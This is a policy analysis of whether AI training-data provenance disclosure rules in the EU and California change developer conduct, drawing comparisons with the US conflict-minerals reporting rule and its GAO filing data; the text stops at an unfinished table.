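# Does provenance disclosure for AI models and datasets change what developers do?

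## What provenance disclosure requires, and whose conduct it is meant to change

Provenance, in artificial intelligence, is the record of where a model or dataset came from, how its makers obtained it and what they did to it. Provenance disclosure means reporting that record to the public, a regulator or a customer. Developers used to decide for themselves whether to disclose it. The European Union has required disclosure since August 2025 from companies that place general-purpose AI models on its market, and California has required it since January 2026 from companies that offer generative AI to the state's residents.

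Developers can publish the documents these duties require without changing how they build models. The AI rules are too new for a study of their effects over several years, but researchers have had time to study a comparable American rule. Since 2014, companies listed in the United States have had to report on the origin of four minerals whose trade helps finance fighting in central Africa. How much we can learn about AI from that research depends on how similar the duties are, and one large difference is who has to report.

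### From a web page to a product

A non-profit might copy fifteen years of bicycle-repair advice from a web forum, along with billions of other pages, and publish it all as a free dataset. An AI company then downloads the dataset, filters it, adds its own material and trains a base model, meaning a general-purpose model built from scratch on large amounts of data. A second firm trains that model further on workshop manuals, which produces a fine-tune. A third firm sells the fine-tune to bicycle shops as a chatbot.

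Upstream means nearer the source and downstream means nearer the final user. Most of these parties are upstream of some and downstream of others. The non-profit, for example, is downstream of the forum and upstream of the AI company. The lineage of the fine-tune is everything it descends from, which includes the base model, the dataset that model was trained on, and the manuals.

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) sorts the companies in this chain into model providers (who develop the model), fine-tuners, integrators (who build a model into a product) and deployers (who use the product at work, like the bicycle shops), and notes that one large company can be several of these at once. The legal duties start with the model provider. Under the rules described here, neither the forum nor the non-profit has to disclose anything unless it also builds models.

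### What the European Union requires

Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the EU's duties, which bind the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines gives a rule of thumb that a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters takes about that much computation, so the rule covers many models.

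The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires four things of providers. They must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must inform the downstream companies that build the model into products. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The fourth duty, and the only one that requires a public document, is to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on an official form.

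The form is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its first part identifies the provider and the model, gives the date the model reached the EU market, and has a "Model dependencies" field for any model that this one derives from. The provider then ticks a size range for each kind of data. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens (word fragments), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the middle range spans a factor of ten thousand. The provider also describes the types of content and the languages, and states when it last collected data.

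The second part covers the sources, and the level of detail varies a great deal from one kind to another.

| Source of the data | What the provider must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one; a general description of the rest | Names of the smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Yes or no, and whether it is text, image, video or audio | Who licensed it, and what it was |
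| Private data from other third parties | Names, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names not yet public |
| Pages the provider crawled, or had crawled | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; dates; types of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains; individual works |
| User data | Whether it used chats with its models or data from its other services, and which services | Amounts |
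| Synthetic data (output of AI models) | Names of the general-purpose models that produced it, if on the market; information about any others | Amounts |
| Anything else, such as scanned books or commissioned human labels | A narrative description | Individual works |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public datasets used for that kind of data, measured after filtering. Small and medium-sized firms list only the top 5% of crawled domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The third part of the form, on processing, covers what the provider did to respect copyright opt-outs and keep illegal material out.

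The bicycle forum's owner wants to know whether the base model learned from the forum's pages. The AI company got them through the non-profit's dataset, so its summary names the dataset, if it was large enough, but not the forum. The summary's list of domains covers only what the company crawled itself or had crawled for it. Even if the company had crawled the forum itself, the list would include the forum only if it ranked in the top tenth by size. The European Commission recommends that providers answer rightsholders' questions about domains below that cutoff, but this is voluntary. The Commission doesn't require more detail because the Act calls for a summary and because it considers the mix of data a trade secret worth protecting.

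#### Derived models

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may itself become a provider. It must then name the original under "Model dependencies", link to the original's summary if there is one, and describe only the data it added. A developer that releases several versions of its own model can publish short summaries that refer back to the first. In principle, a reader could trace a model's lineage by following these links.

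In practice, few fine-tuners will have to write one. According to the European Commission, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the base model in the example took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the second firm would need more than 3 × 10²⁴ of its own, far more than fine-tuning on workshop manuals takes. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall outside the duty and presents this as a way to spare small developers. So the second firm publishes nothing, and the public lineage ends at the base model.

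That threshold is the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. It also measures effort, whereas Teichmann would consider how far the model's behaviour has changed, or whether the new use is high-risk. Veale and Quintais (2026), in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, count fine-tuning along the value chain, open-source models and non-commercial models among the loopholes that companies could use to avoid the rules.

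A model can also derive from another through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. This doesn't require access to the older model's internals. In the synthetic-data field, the developer must name the older model if it is on the market.

#### What downstream companies receive

Customers who build on a model are entitled to more information than the public. The provider must give them, without being asked, the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and information on the type, provenance and curation of its training data. Teichmann describes this as a pipeline limited by how complete the upstream documentation is.

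The Act exempts providers from giving their customers this information if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the numbers that training produces) and architecture public. The exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and exempt providers must still provide the public summary and the copyright policy. A firm that fine-tunes a smaller open model therefore knows roughly as much about the model's origins as any member of the public.

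#### Dates and fines

Since 2 August 2025, providers of new models have had to publish the summary by the day the model reaches the market. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. If they cannot recover some of the information despite their best efforts, they may say so and justify the gap. A provider that continues training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a material change to it.

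The AI Office could not fine anyone for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Office may verify that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check work by work whether particular content was in the training data.

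### What California requires

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013 or AB 2013, is about two pages long. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a database copy of the statute, gives the whole text. Since 1 January 2026 a developer must post documentation on its website about the data behind any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 and open to Californians, paid or free. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve items:

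1. their sources or owners;
2. how they serve the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
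9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified them, and for what purpose;
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used them;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

Half of these begin with "whether", so a developer can answer them with a yes or no. A developer that trained on one copyrighted novel can give the same answer to the fifth as one that trained on a million.

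AB 2013 is stricter than the EU rule on one point, because it has no one-third threshold. Anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use is a developer, and the definition expressly includes fine-tuning that materially changes what the system does. The firm with the workshop manuals would have to post a summary in California but not in Europe. That summary would describe the firm's own data, but the twelve items do not include the name of the base model. The statute exempts systems used only for security, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defence systems made solely for federal bodies.

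LawAI, a legal research group, notes that California's AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own and does not specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. The statute would likely be enforced through the state's general Unfair Competition Law, at the Attorney General's discretion. The law firm Crowell & Moring adds in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the statute has no provision on trade secrets, an omission that was soon litigated.

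Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, arguing that it takes trade secrets without compensation and compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the appeal court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026), so the disclosure duty remains in force for now.

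### The minerals rule in three steps

The older duty comes from Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. Congress wanted to cut the income that armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo draw from mining, so it told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, to write a rule. The Section 1502 rule followed in 2012 and covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold (3TG).

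A listed company first works out whether its products need any of the four minerals. If they do, it makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". If that inquiry suggests the minerals may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, the company carries out due diligence to try to establish their source and chain of custody, and reports what it found.

The conflict minerals rule does not ban any purchases, so a company may buy from a mine that a militia controls as long as it reports truthfully. It may also report that it could not find out where its minerals came from. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that many companies still do this.

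### Who reports on whom

A phone maker that files under the Section 1502 rule usually does not know which mine its tantalum came from. It has to ask the firm that sold it the component, which asks the smelter, which asks the trader. The duty falls on the buyer, but Congress hoped to change conduct at the other end of the supply chain. The questions put pressure on suppliers because a supplier that cannot answer may lose the order.

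The AI rules, by contrast, bind the developer and require it to report on itself. The developer ran the crawler, signed the licences and chose the datasets, so it either has the records or could have kept them, and it doesn't need to press anyone else for them. Even for a public dataset that someone else compiled, the EU form lets a provider enter "not known" for the dates of collection. The AI rules have no counterpart to the country-of-origin inquiry, and the non-profit in the bicycle example may never get a question from anyone.

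A developer that discloses where its training data came from is reporting its own conduct, so the facts are easier to find but more awkward to disclose than they are for a company reporting on its suppliers. A phone maker that discovers a bad smelter in its supply chain can drop it and buy elsewhere. A developer that discovers pirated books in its training data has probably already finished training the model, and the intended readers of its disclosure include rightsholders who might sue.

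In both the EU and California, disclosure puts pressure on developers only if someone reads it and acts on it. The European Commission expects the summaries to help rightsholders enforce copyright, people exercise their data-protection rights, downstream firms judge how diverse the data is, and researchers study possible harms. It also expects this transparency to contribute to developers' compliance with copyright law. In California the intended reader is the consumer. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* cites a legislative analysis that describes the aim as letting people compare competing systems. The judge in the xAI case reasoned similarly in the order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes.

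A mechanism like the one for minerals could still develop under the AI rules. Although neither law requires it to, the firm with the chat window could refuse any model whose lineage it cannot see, and the second firm would then have to ask the AI company about that lineage.

### Four outcomes to look for

The most obvious result of a disclosure duty is compliance cost, which includes the staff time, lawyers, audits and software needed to produce the statement. This spending is evidence that a company did something, but not evidence that it changed how it bought or scraped data or trained models.

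Supplier exit means withdrawing from a market or region instead of tracing and reporting, a change in conduct that lawmakers seldom intend. With minerals, it means buyers abandoning all of a country's mines, including honestly run ones. With AI, it would mean a developer keeping a model out of Europe or a dataset maker taking a collection offline.

A company may also make false statements, either by lying or by repeating in good faith a lie told by someone earlier in the supply chain. Good-faith errors are more likely when supply chains are long, as they are for minerals. A developer reporting on its own crawler is less likely to make such errors, though an incomplete answer at a "high level" can mislead without being false.

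The laws are ultimately meant to change what happens at the source. For minerals, that would mean armed groups losing the revenue. For AI, it means that a developer acquires or uses data differently. It might drop a dataset, pay for a licence instead of scraping, obey an opt-out it used to ignore, or pick another base model because of where the first one came from.

Publishing a summary is none of these things, and a summary is a poor way to detect them. A developer that goes from one licence to fifty gives the same "yes" on the EU form in both years. One that stops scraping a thousand small sites may still report the same list of top domains. Evidence of change at the source must also come from elsewhere, such as crawler logs, contracts, court records or the datasets themselves.

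Even a real change in developers' conduct may have a cause other than disclosure. Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary and to have a copyright policy. The policy requirement regulates conduct directly, because the policy must "identify and comply with" opt-outs. Both requirements began to apply on the same day. If a developer started to respect opt-outs in the autumn of 2025, the date alone would not show whether the cause was the summary requirement, the policy requirement, or fear of a lawsuit under existing copyright law.

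## Theory: when a duty to disclose changes what the discloser does

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen American and international disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure*. They describe a successful policy as a chain of steps: a company publishes information, users notice and understand it, users change their choices (for example, by buying from someone else), and the company notices and responds in a way that serves the policy's aim. If each of these four steps had an independent 75% chance of working, the whole chain would work less than a third of the time.

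In the bicycle example, the firm that sells the chatbot would have to read the base model's summary, see that the data came from people who never agreed to its use, and switch to another model. The AI company would then have to work out that it lost the customer over data rather than price. Any of these steps can fail. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure policies are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive. The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for, and disclosers kept looking for loopholes.

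Two other arguments for disclosure depend less on ordinary readers. The reputational argument is that a company fears being publicly linked to a bad source, so a disclosure statement may change what it does even if only one journalist or campaign group reads it. Baik and colleagues tested this argument on companies subject to the minerals rule.

According to the deterrence argument, a duty to disclose can change what a developer does before anyone reads the disclosure. A developer that knows in March that it must describe its data in September will avoid sources it wouldn't want to name. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a plausible example in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. Some AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output, and a developer that has to disclose how it produced its synthetic data may be less willing to break those terms. This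 deterrent works only if the developer has to name the models that produced the data, which the EU requires but AB 2013 does not.

### Reasons not to read, not to look and not to tell

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are sceptical of mandated disclosure in general. In Shen and colleagues' summary of their view, most people find the flood of mandated information neither understandable nor useful. American home loans come with some fifty disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do little to curb predatory lending. If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, the chain usually breaks at its second step, and more detail makes the problem worse.

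Another objection is that a duty to disclose can discourage a company from finding out the facts. Kalkanci and Plambeck (2016), in *Managing Supplier Social & Environmental Impacts with Voluntary vs. Mandatory Disclosure*, model a manager who wants to keep the company's market value high. The company has to pay to learn about a supplier's pollution or safety violations, and it can't reduce harms it doesn't know about.

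A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the manager might not investigate. Suppose a supplier is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and a dirty one will eventually cost the buyer $10 million. Investors don't know which kind the supplier is, so they value the buyer $5 million lower. An investigation costs $1 million.

If disclosure is voluntary, the manager can announce good news and recover the $5 million, or keep quiet about bad news and lose nothing, as long as investors can't tell that there was an investigation. The average gain is $2.5 million, which is more than the $1 million the investigation costs, so the manager investigates. Under a mandate the manager has to announce bad news too, and the company's value then falls by another $5 million. That reduces the average gain to zero, so the manager doesn't investigate. This result holds only if the problem is expensive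 to fix. If the manager could clean up a dirty supplier for $2 million, investigating would be worthwhile even under the mandate.

The objection has less force against AI developers, because they usually know where their data came from. In *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024) compared disclosure rules by how much information they give the market. When a firm can't see its suppliers' conduct, the market learns most if the firm may investigate privately and choose what to disclose. When the firm already knows, mandatory disclosure does better. The second case covers data a developer crawled itself, but a dataset it downloaded from someone else may fall under the first, and the developer could choose not to look closely into where that data came from.

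For AI developers, the bigger problem is that truthful disclosure can get them sued, because a specific statement gives claimants evidence that a vague one would not. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally prefer a small penalty for breaking a disclosure law to a large liability under copyright or privacy law. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, likewise says that copyright litigation, which has already led to the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement with authors, has encouraged developers to be opaque.

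### What each aim requires

Even a reader who wants to act may not get the right information, because a law may require less disclosure than its stated aims need. Shen and colleagues call this shortfall the specification gap. They divide disclosure into levels and work out the minimum level for each aim.

| Level | What the developer reveals | Aims that need at least this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, types of source, processing, and whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material | Letting consumers avoid products trained on personal data |
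| 1b. Supply-chain information | When, how and from whom the developer got the data; licences, vendors and data workers' pay | Checking compliance with licences and terms of use; letting customers choose products made with fairly paid labour |
| 2a. Membership access | Whether a given document is in the data | Letting people find out whether a model learned from their book or personal details; checking for leaked test questions |
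| 2b. Subset access | A sample of the data | Judging whether the data represents a population |
| 2c. Full access | All of the data | The same, where a sample isn't enough |

AB 2013 stops at level 1, and so does most of the EU form. The owner of the bicycle forum needs level 2a, which no current policy requires. The EU form helps a little, because if the summary links to the non-profit's dataset, the owner could download it and search for the forum's pages. That wouldn't show whether the AI company filtered those pages out before training.

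AB 2013 is vague partly because of how it became law. The burden of disclosure falls on a few companies with good reason to lobby, while the benefits are spread over millions of people. According to Shen and colleagues, the first version required "a description" of the data. After objections about feasibility and trade secrets, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and later allowed general ranges for the number of data points.

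#### Enforcement and impact

The second gap Shen and colleagues identify is in enforcement. They use food labels as a warning because advocates of AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

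No one can find out by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or how much the workers who labelled it earned, whereas food inspectors can send a sample to a laboratory. Private lawsuits don't fill this gap in California. A novelist who sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law must show a financial loss from the developer's failure to disclose, which is harder than showing a loss from the copying itself. A novelist who won could get an injunction or restitution but no civil penalty, and so would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

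The third gap is in impact, since accurate and well-enforced disclosure may still not change what developers do. Consumers can punish a developer only if they can switch to one with different practices, and most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. Companies can also comply in ways that make the information useless. When American law made sesame a labelled allergen, more products began listing it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried little risk of a penalty. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by stating that any of its datasets may include copyrighted material.

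The argument about impact concerns consumers and is weaker for rightsholders. A publisher can sue without having an alternative chatbot to switch to, but it needs evidence. The risk of litigation therefore discourages developers from being candid, but it is also one of the few things that could make them regret their choice of data.

Orr argues that even complete information about a dataset's contents would not be enough, because it reveals little about why a developer chose them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, for example, but the public doesn't know how these crawlers find and prioritise new pages. Such design decisions can tilt a dataset towards older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Documentation written afterwards makes improvised decisions look like an orderly process, which hides the points at which someone could have objected.

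This criticism matters more for some aims than for others. An author seeking payment mainly needs to know that a book was in the data, but anyone studying bias or whether disclosure works needs the developer's reasons. For example, a memo explaining that a team dropped a dataset to avoid having to name it would be good evidence of deterrence.

### A developer's choice in numbers

A small model shows how these arguments fit together. Every input here is invented except the two legal penalties. A developer with a turnover of $3 billion is preparing to train a model and holds a large collection of unlicensed books. It can do one of three things:

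- Use the books and publish a detailed statement that names the collection.
- Use the books and publish a vague statement.
- Replace the books with licensed or public-domain material for $60 million, after which an honest statement is harmless.

If rightsholders sue and win, the developer pays them *L*, which starts at $400 million. They have a 50% chance of winning after a detailed statement, because it hands them evidence. After a vague one they have a 10% chance, because they have to learn of the books some other way, such as a leak. A vague statement also risks a penalty *F*, which the regulator detects and imposes with probability *q*. The expected costs are:

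- detailed statement: 0.5 × *L*
- vague statement: 0.1 × *L* + *q* × *F*
- replacement: $60 million

Shen and colleagues report that the California penalty is $2,500 per violation. The EU's maximum penalty, 3% of turnover, would be $90 million for this developer.

| Setting | Detailed ($m) | Vague ($m) | Replace ($m) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 200 | 40 | 60 | Vague |
| California, one violation, certain detection | 200 | 40.0025 | 60 | Vague |
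| EU, 10% chance of the full fine | 200 | 49 | 60 | Vague |
| EU, 50% chance of the full fine | 200 | 85 | 60 | Replace |
| EU, 50% chance, claims of only $20m | 10 | 47 | 60 | Detailed |
| No penalty, claims of $800m | 400 | 80 | 60 | Replace |

The California penalty makes almost no difference to the decision. AB 2013 doesn't define what counts as one violation, and this developer would replace the books only if a court counted more than 8,000. The EU fine changes the decision once the chance of paying it in full rises above about 22%. For a company with ten times the turnover and otherwise the same inputs, a chance of just over 2% would be enough.

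With $400 million at stake in claims, a detailed statement is never the cheapest choice, so under enough pressure the developer goes straight from a vague statement to replacing the books. When the claims are small, the same pressure leads the developer to disclose honestly and keep the books. In the last row, the claims are so large that the developer replaces the books even without a disclosure law.

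The deterrence argument depends on developers being unable to disclose vaguely. A developer that must either disclose candidly and lose $200 million or spend $60 million on new data will buy the new data. Damage to reputation also makes candid disclosure worse for the developer, so it too changes conduct only if the developer can't be vague.

In the EU, vague answers may also be legal for some kinds of data. If a vague answer satisfies the official form, *q* is zero no matter how large the fine is.

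The model leaves out the developer's option to lie, the value of trade secrets, and claims over models that the developer has already trained. New licences wouldn't erase those claims.

The size of *L* also depends on the courts. In the United States, Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, reports that the courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. In Europe, a publisher's case against Google has reached the EU's Court of Justice. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court that the questions about training are hypothetical in that case, but discussed them anyway. The opinion treats training as involving the reproduction of works but, in examining the exception for text and data mining, finds no conflict with the works' normal exploitation and no unreasonable prejudice to rightsholders. If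 the Court eventually takes a similar view, European claims over training could be limited to works whose owners had opted out or whose copies were unlawful. Developers would then have less to fear from detailed statements and less reason to change their data.

### Other legal designs

#### A presumption of use

A legislature could make vague statements more expensive by creating a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the developer used a work unless the developer proves otherwise. Suppose this raises the rightsholders' chance of winning after a vague statement from 10% to 40%. The vague option then costs $160 million before any fine, so the developer replaces the books, as it would at any chance above 15%.

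The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution of 10 March, favours a presumption that applies when a developer has not been fully transparent, which would require an itemised list of every copyrighted work used. A developer that lost in court would also pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) does not commit to a presumption, only to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need. The Commission has since consulted on the use of copyrighted content in AI, with a deadline of 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

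France has come closer to legislating. A bill from Senator Laure Darcos would presume use in civil cases whenever an indication from a system's development, deployment or output makes it plausible. The Senate passed it unanimously in April 2026. According to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026), a National Assembly committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reports that the deputies ran out of time to vote on the bill the next day.

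Opponents of the bill say that developers can't prove that they didn't use a work. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) makes this argument and adds that the law would multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. In the model, a developer that replaced the unlicensed books would then still lose some cases. If it lost 30% of them, replacement would cost $180 million in total, more than the $160 million for staying vague, so the developer would keep the unlicensed books. A presumption therefore works only if honest developers can rebut it, which they could do with good records of what they trained on. The European Parliament's version has the advantage that a developer can avoid the presumption by disclosing fully.

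#### Telling a regulator or a claimant

Confidential disclosure would lower the cost of a truthful filing. Suppose the developer can give the full list to a regulator while the public sees only an outline, and that this raises the rightsholders' chance of winning only slightly, from 10% to 12%. A truthful filing then costs $48 million, just below the $49 million for a vague statement with a 10% chance of the EU fine. The developer therefore tells the truth, but it also keeps the books in its training data. The regulator would have to act on the list or pass it on to change the developer's choice of data. The European Parliament suggests having the EU's Intellectual Property Office notify rightsholders when a developer has used their work, which would give them much the same evidence as a detailed public statement.

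Subpoenas give the information only to people who ask for it. The TRAIN Act, one of the bills in the US Congress that Giella discusses, would let copyright owners subpoena training records if they believe in good faith that a developer used their work. If this power raised their chance of winning after a vague statement to 30%, a vague statement would cost the developer $120 million, and the developer would replace the books instead. The developer might also keep fewer records, so the law would also need to require developers to keep them.

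Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced another bill, the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act, in February 2026. The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), an intellectual-property advocacy group, welcomed it as a step towards transparency. Congress has not settled the copyright question, and bills that don't pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse.

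#### Conditions on market access

A government could also refuse to let a model onto its market without a detailed statement. A developer that stayed vague would then lose its profits there instead of paying a fine. A developer that expected $300 million in profit from Europe would replace the books. One that expected only $15 million could leave Europe and stay vague elsewhere at a total cost of $55 million, which is less than the $60 million it would cost to replace the books.

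The European Parliament wants EU copyright rules to cover every AI provider that serves the EU, wherever it trained its models. Developers could then no longer escape the rules by training abroad, but they could still choose not to sell in Europe. In France, technology companies have already warned that the Darcos bill could drive some models out of the country, though Boero (2026) notes in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that they did not say which models.

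## Company filings under the conflict-minerals rule and what they cost

More than a thousand companies a year file a short document, Form SD, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under the Section 1502 rule, and most attach a longer Conflict Minerals Report on their due diligence. GAO has counted the filings since they began in 2014 and reads a random sample of them each year. The table shows GAO's estimates of what companies found when they asked whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. The percentages have a margin of error of up to ten points, and companies that gave no clear answer make up the remainder.

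| Year | Companies filing | Minerals may come from the region | Minerals do not, or are scrap | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | 4% | 26% | 67% |
| 2015 | 1,283 | 29% | 20% | 42% |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 25% | 24% | 41% |
| 2017 | 1,165 | 32% | 21% | 34% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 38% | 18% | 27% |
| 2019 | 1,083 | 35% | 15% | 36% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 42% | 16% | 29% |
| 2021 | 1,021 | 41% | 25% | 31% |
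| 2022 | 1,005 | 35% | 15% | 41% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 47% | 16% | 33% |

The number of filings fell by about a quarter between 2014 and 2022. SEC officials told GAO that mergers, companies leaving the stock market and changes of business could explain the fall. People in the industry suggested that some companies had stopped filing because they didn't expect the SEC to punish them.

Companies learned most between the first and second years, when the share that couldn't tell where their minerals came from dropped from 67% to 42%. Progress since then has been slow and uneven. In its report on the 2022 filings, GAO concluded that companies' findings had not changed significantly since 2015. A year later it found a significant rise, from 49% of companies reaching a preliminary finding in 2015 to 63% in 2023. The samples are small, so the conclusion depends a good deal on which year the comparison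 ends.

The 63% also includes companies that know little about where their minerals came from. A company counts if it has reason to believe that some of its minerals may have come from the region, even if it doesn't know which mine or country.

### What due diligence turned up

An estimated 94% of the companies that filed in 2023 went on to conduct due diligence. Of these, GAO estimates, 62% could not determine whether their minerals came from the region, 33% concluded that they may have, and 5% gave no clear answer. More companies suspected a link to the region before due diligence (47%) than after it. One likely reason is that suppliers often send a list of every smelter they use for any customer. A company with such a list has reason to suspect that its minerals came from Congo but can't tell from the list whether they did.

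The rule is meant to reveal whether companies' minerals financed armed groups. In GAO's 2023 sample, only 15% of the companies that did due diligence said they could determine this, and all of those said their minerals had not. When the law was new, Woody (2012) predicted in *Conflict Minerals Legislation* that it would prove meaningless, because a company that reported buying conflict minerals would face nothing worse than "naming and shaming". No company in GAO's sample reported anything that would expose it even to that.

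Companies may have cleaned up their supply chains, so that those able to trace their minerals had nothing bad to report. Or companies with doubtful suppliers may have failed to trace their minerals, either because they didn't look hard or because they stopped before they found a problem. Kalkanci and Plambeck's model of the reluctant manager would predict the second explanation, but a filing looks the same in both cases.

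### Why companies could not find out

In 2023 an estimated 95% of companies began by sending their suppliers a questionnaire, and nearly all of them used the same industry form, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template. Suppliers pass the form up the supply chain until someone names a smelter. GAO found that 42% of the companies that sent questionnaires reported not getting all of them back, and 43% of filers complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some distributors refused to take part because they hadn't manufactured anything.

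Once a company has the names of the smelters, it can check them against a list of certified smelters, which have passed an industry audit of where their ore comes from. There are few smelters compared with mines or factories, so they are the easiest place to check. About 79% of companies used data from such audits in 2023. But smelters regard the origin of their ore as a trade secret, and some audit programmes publish only a combined list of the countries their smelters buy from. A company can therefore know that its smelter passed the audit but not which country the ore came from.

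*Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (Kim and Davis, 2016) examined which companies manage to trace their minerals, using all the reports from 2014 and 2015, about 1,300 a year. Almost 80% of the companies that filed in 2014 could not determine the country of origin, and only 1% could certify their products as conflict-free beyond reasonable doubt. According to Journalist's Resource's *Conflict Minerals and Firms’ Ignorance over Their Supply Chains* (2016), the study compared companies by the complexity of their organisation and supply chain, their leverage over suppliers and their public profile. Companies that operated in many countries, and those with large and dispersed supply chains, were less likely to declare their products conflict-free.

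Kim and Davis blame outsourcing in their Harvard Business Review article, *80% Of Companies Don't Know If Their Products Contain Conflict Minerals* (2017). They contrast Ford's old River Rouge plant, which made its own steel and glass as well as cars, with Apple, which works with at least 200 suppliers and 242 smelters and refineries. Each extra tier of suppliers adds people who may not know where the minerals came from, may not reply or may answer incorrectly.

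Complexity is probably only part of the explanation, because a company may be unwilling to declare a product conflict-free even when it knows that it is. Since 2014, only companies that make the claim have had to pay for an independent audit. A multinational with a famous brand also has more to lose if the claim turns out to be false.

Kim and Davis's finding matters mostly for AI developers that use other people's data. A developer that trained on forty downloaded datasets, some compiled from older ones, is in much the same position as an electronics company.

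### What compliance cost

Before any company had filed, forecasts of the cost ranged from $71.2 million to $16 billion. The SEC made the lowest forecast when it first proposed the rule. Tulane University researchers thought this far too low, partly because it left out many of the firms the law would affect. They argued that firms would need new tracing systems from the mine to the final manufacturer for disclosure to work.

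They thought the highest forecast, $9 billion to $16 billion from the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), was too high because it overestimated the number of suppliers and took too little account of how many serve several listed companies. A solder maker with fifty listed customers doesn't need a separate tracing system for each.

Tulane's own forecast of the rule's cost was $7.93 billion. The forecast drew on a survey by IPC, a trade body for electronics manufacturers that had objected to the draft rule. IPC then publicised the result in a press release titled *Dodd-Frank Regulations found 100X more costly than SEC estimate*.

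When the SEC adopted the final rule in 2012, it raised its cost forecast to between $3 billion and $4 billion initially and $207 million to $609 million a year after that, according to GAO. Schwartz and Nelson examined the SEC's calculation in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule* and called the result baseless because it rested on unsound models and data. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016), they noted that publications had repeated the figure more than 10,000 times and that even courts had deferred to it.

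In June 2014, just after the first filings, Tulane asked companies what they had spent. MSCI's *SEC’s Conflict Minerals Rule Cost $709.7 Million* (2014), a note from a metals trade association, reports that the 112 companies that responded had spent an average of $545,962 each. Tulane estimated the $709.7 million total by multiplying this average by the roughly 1,300 companies that had to comply.

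| Estimate | What it covered | Total |
|---|---|---|
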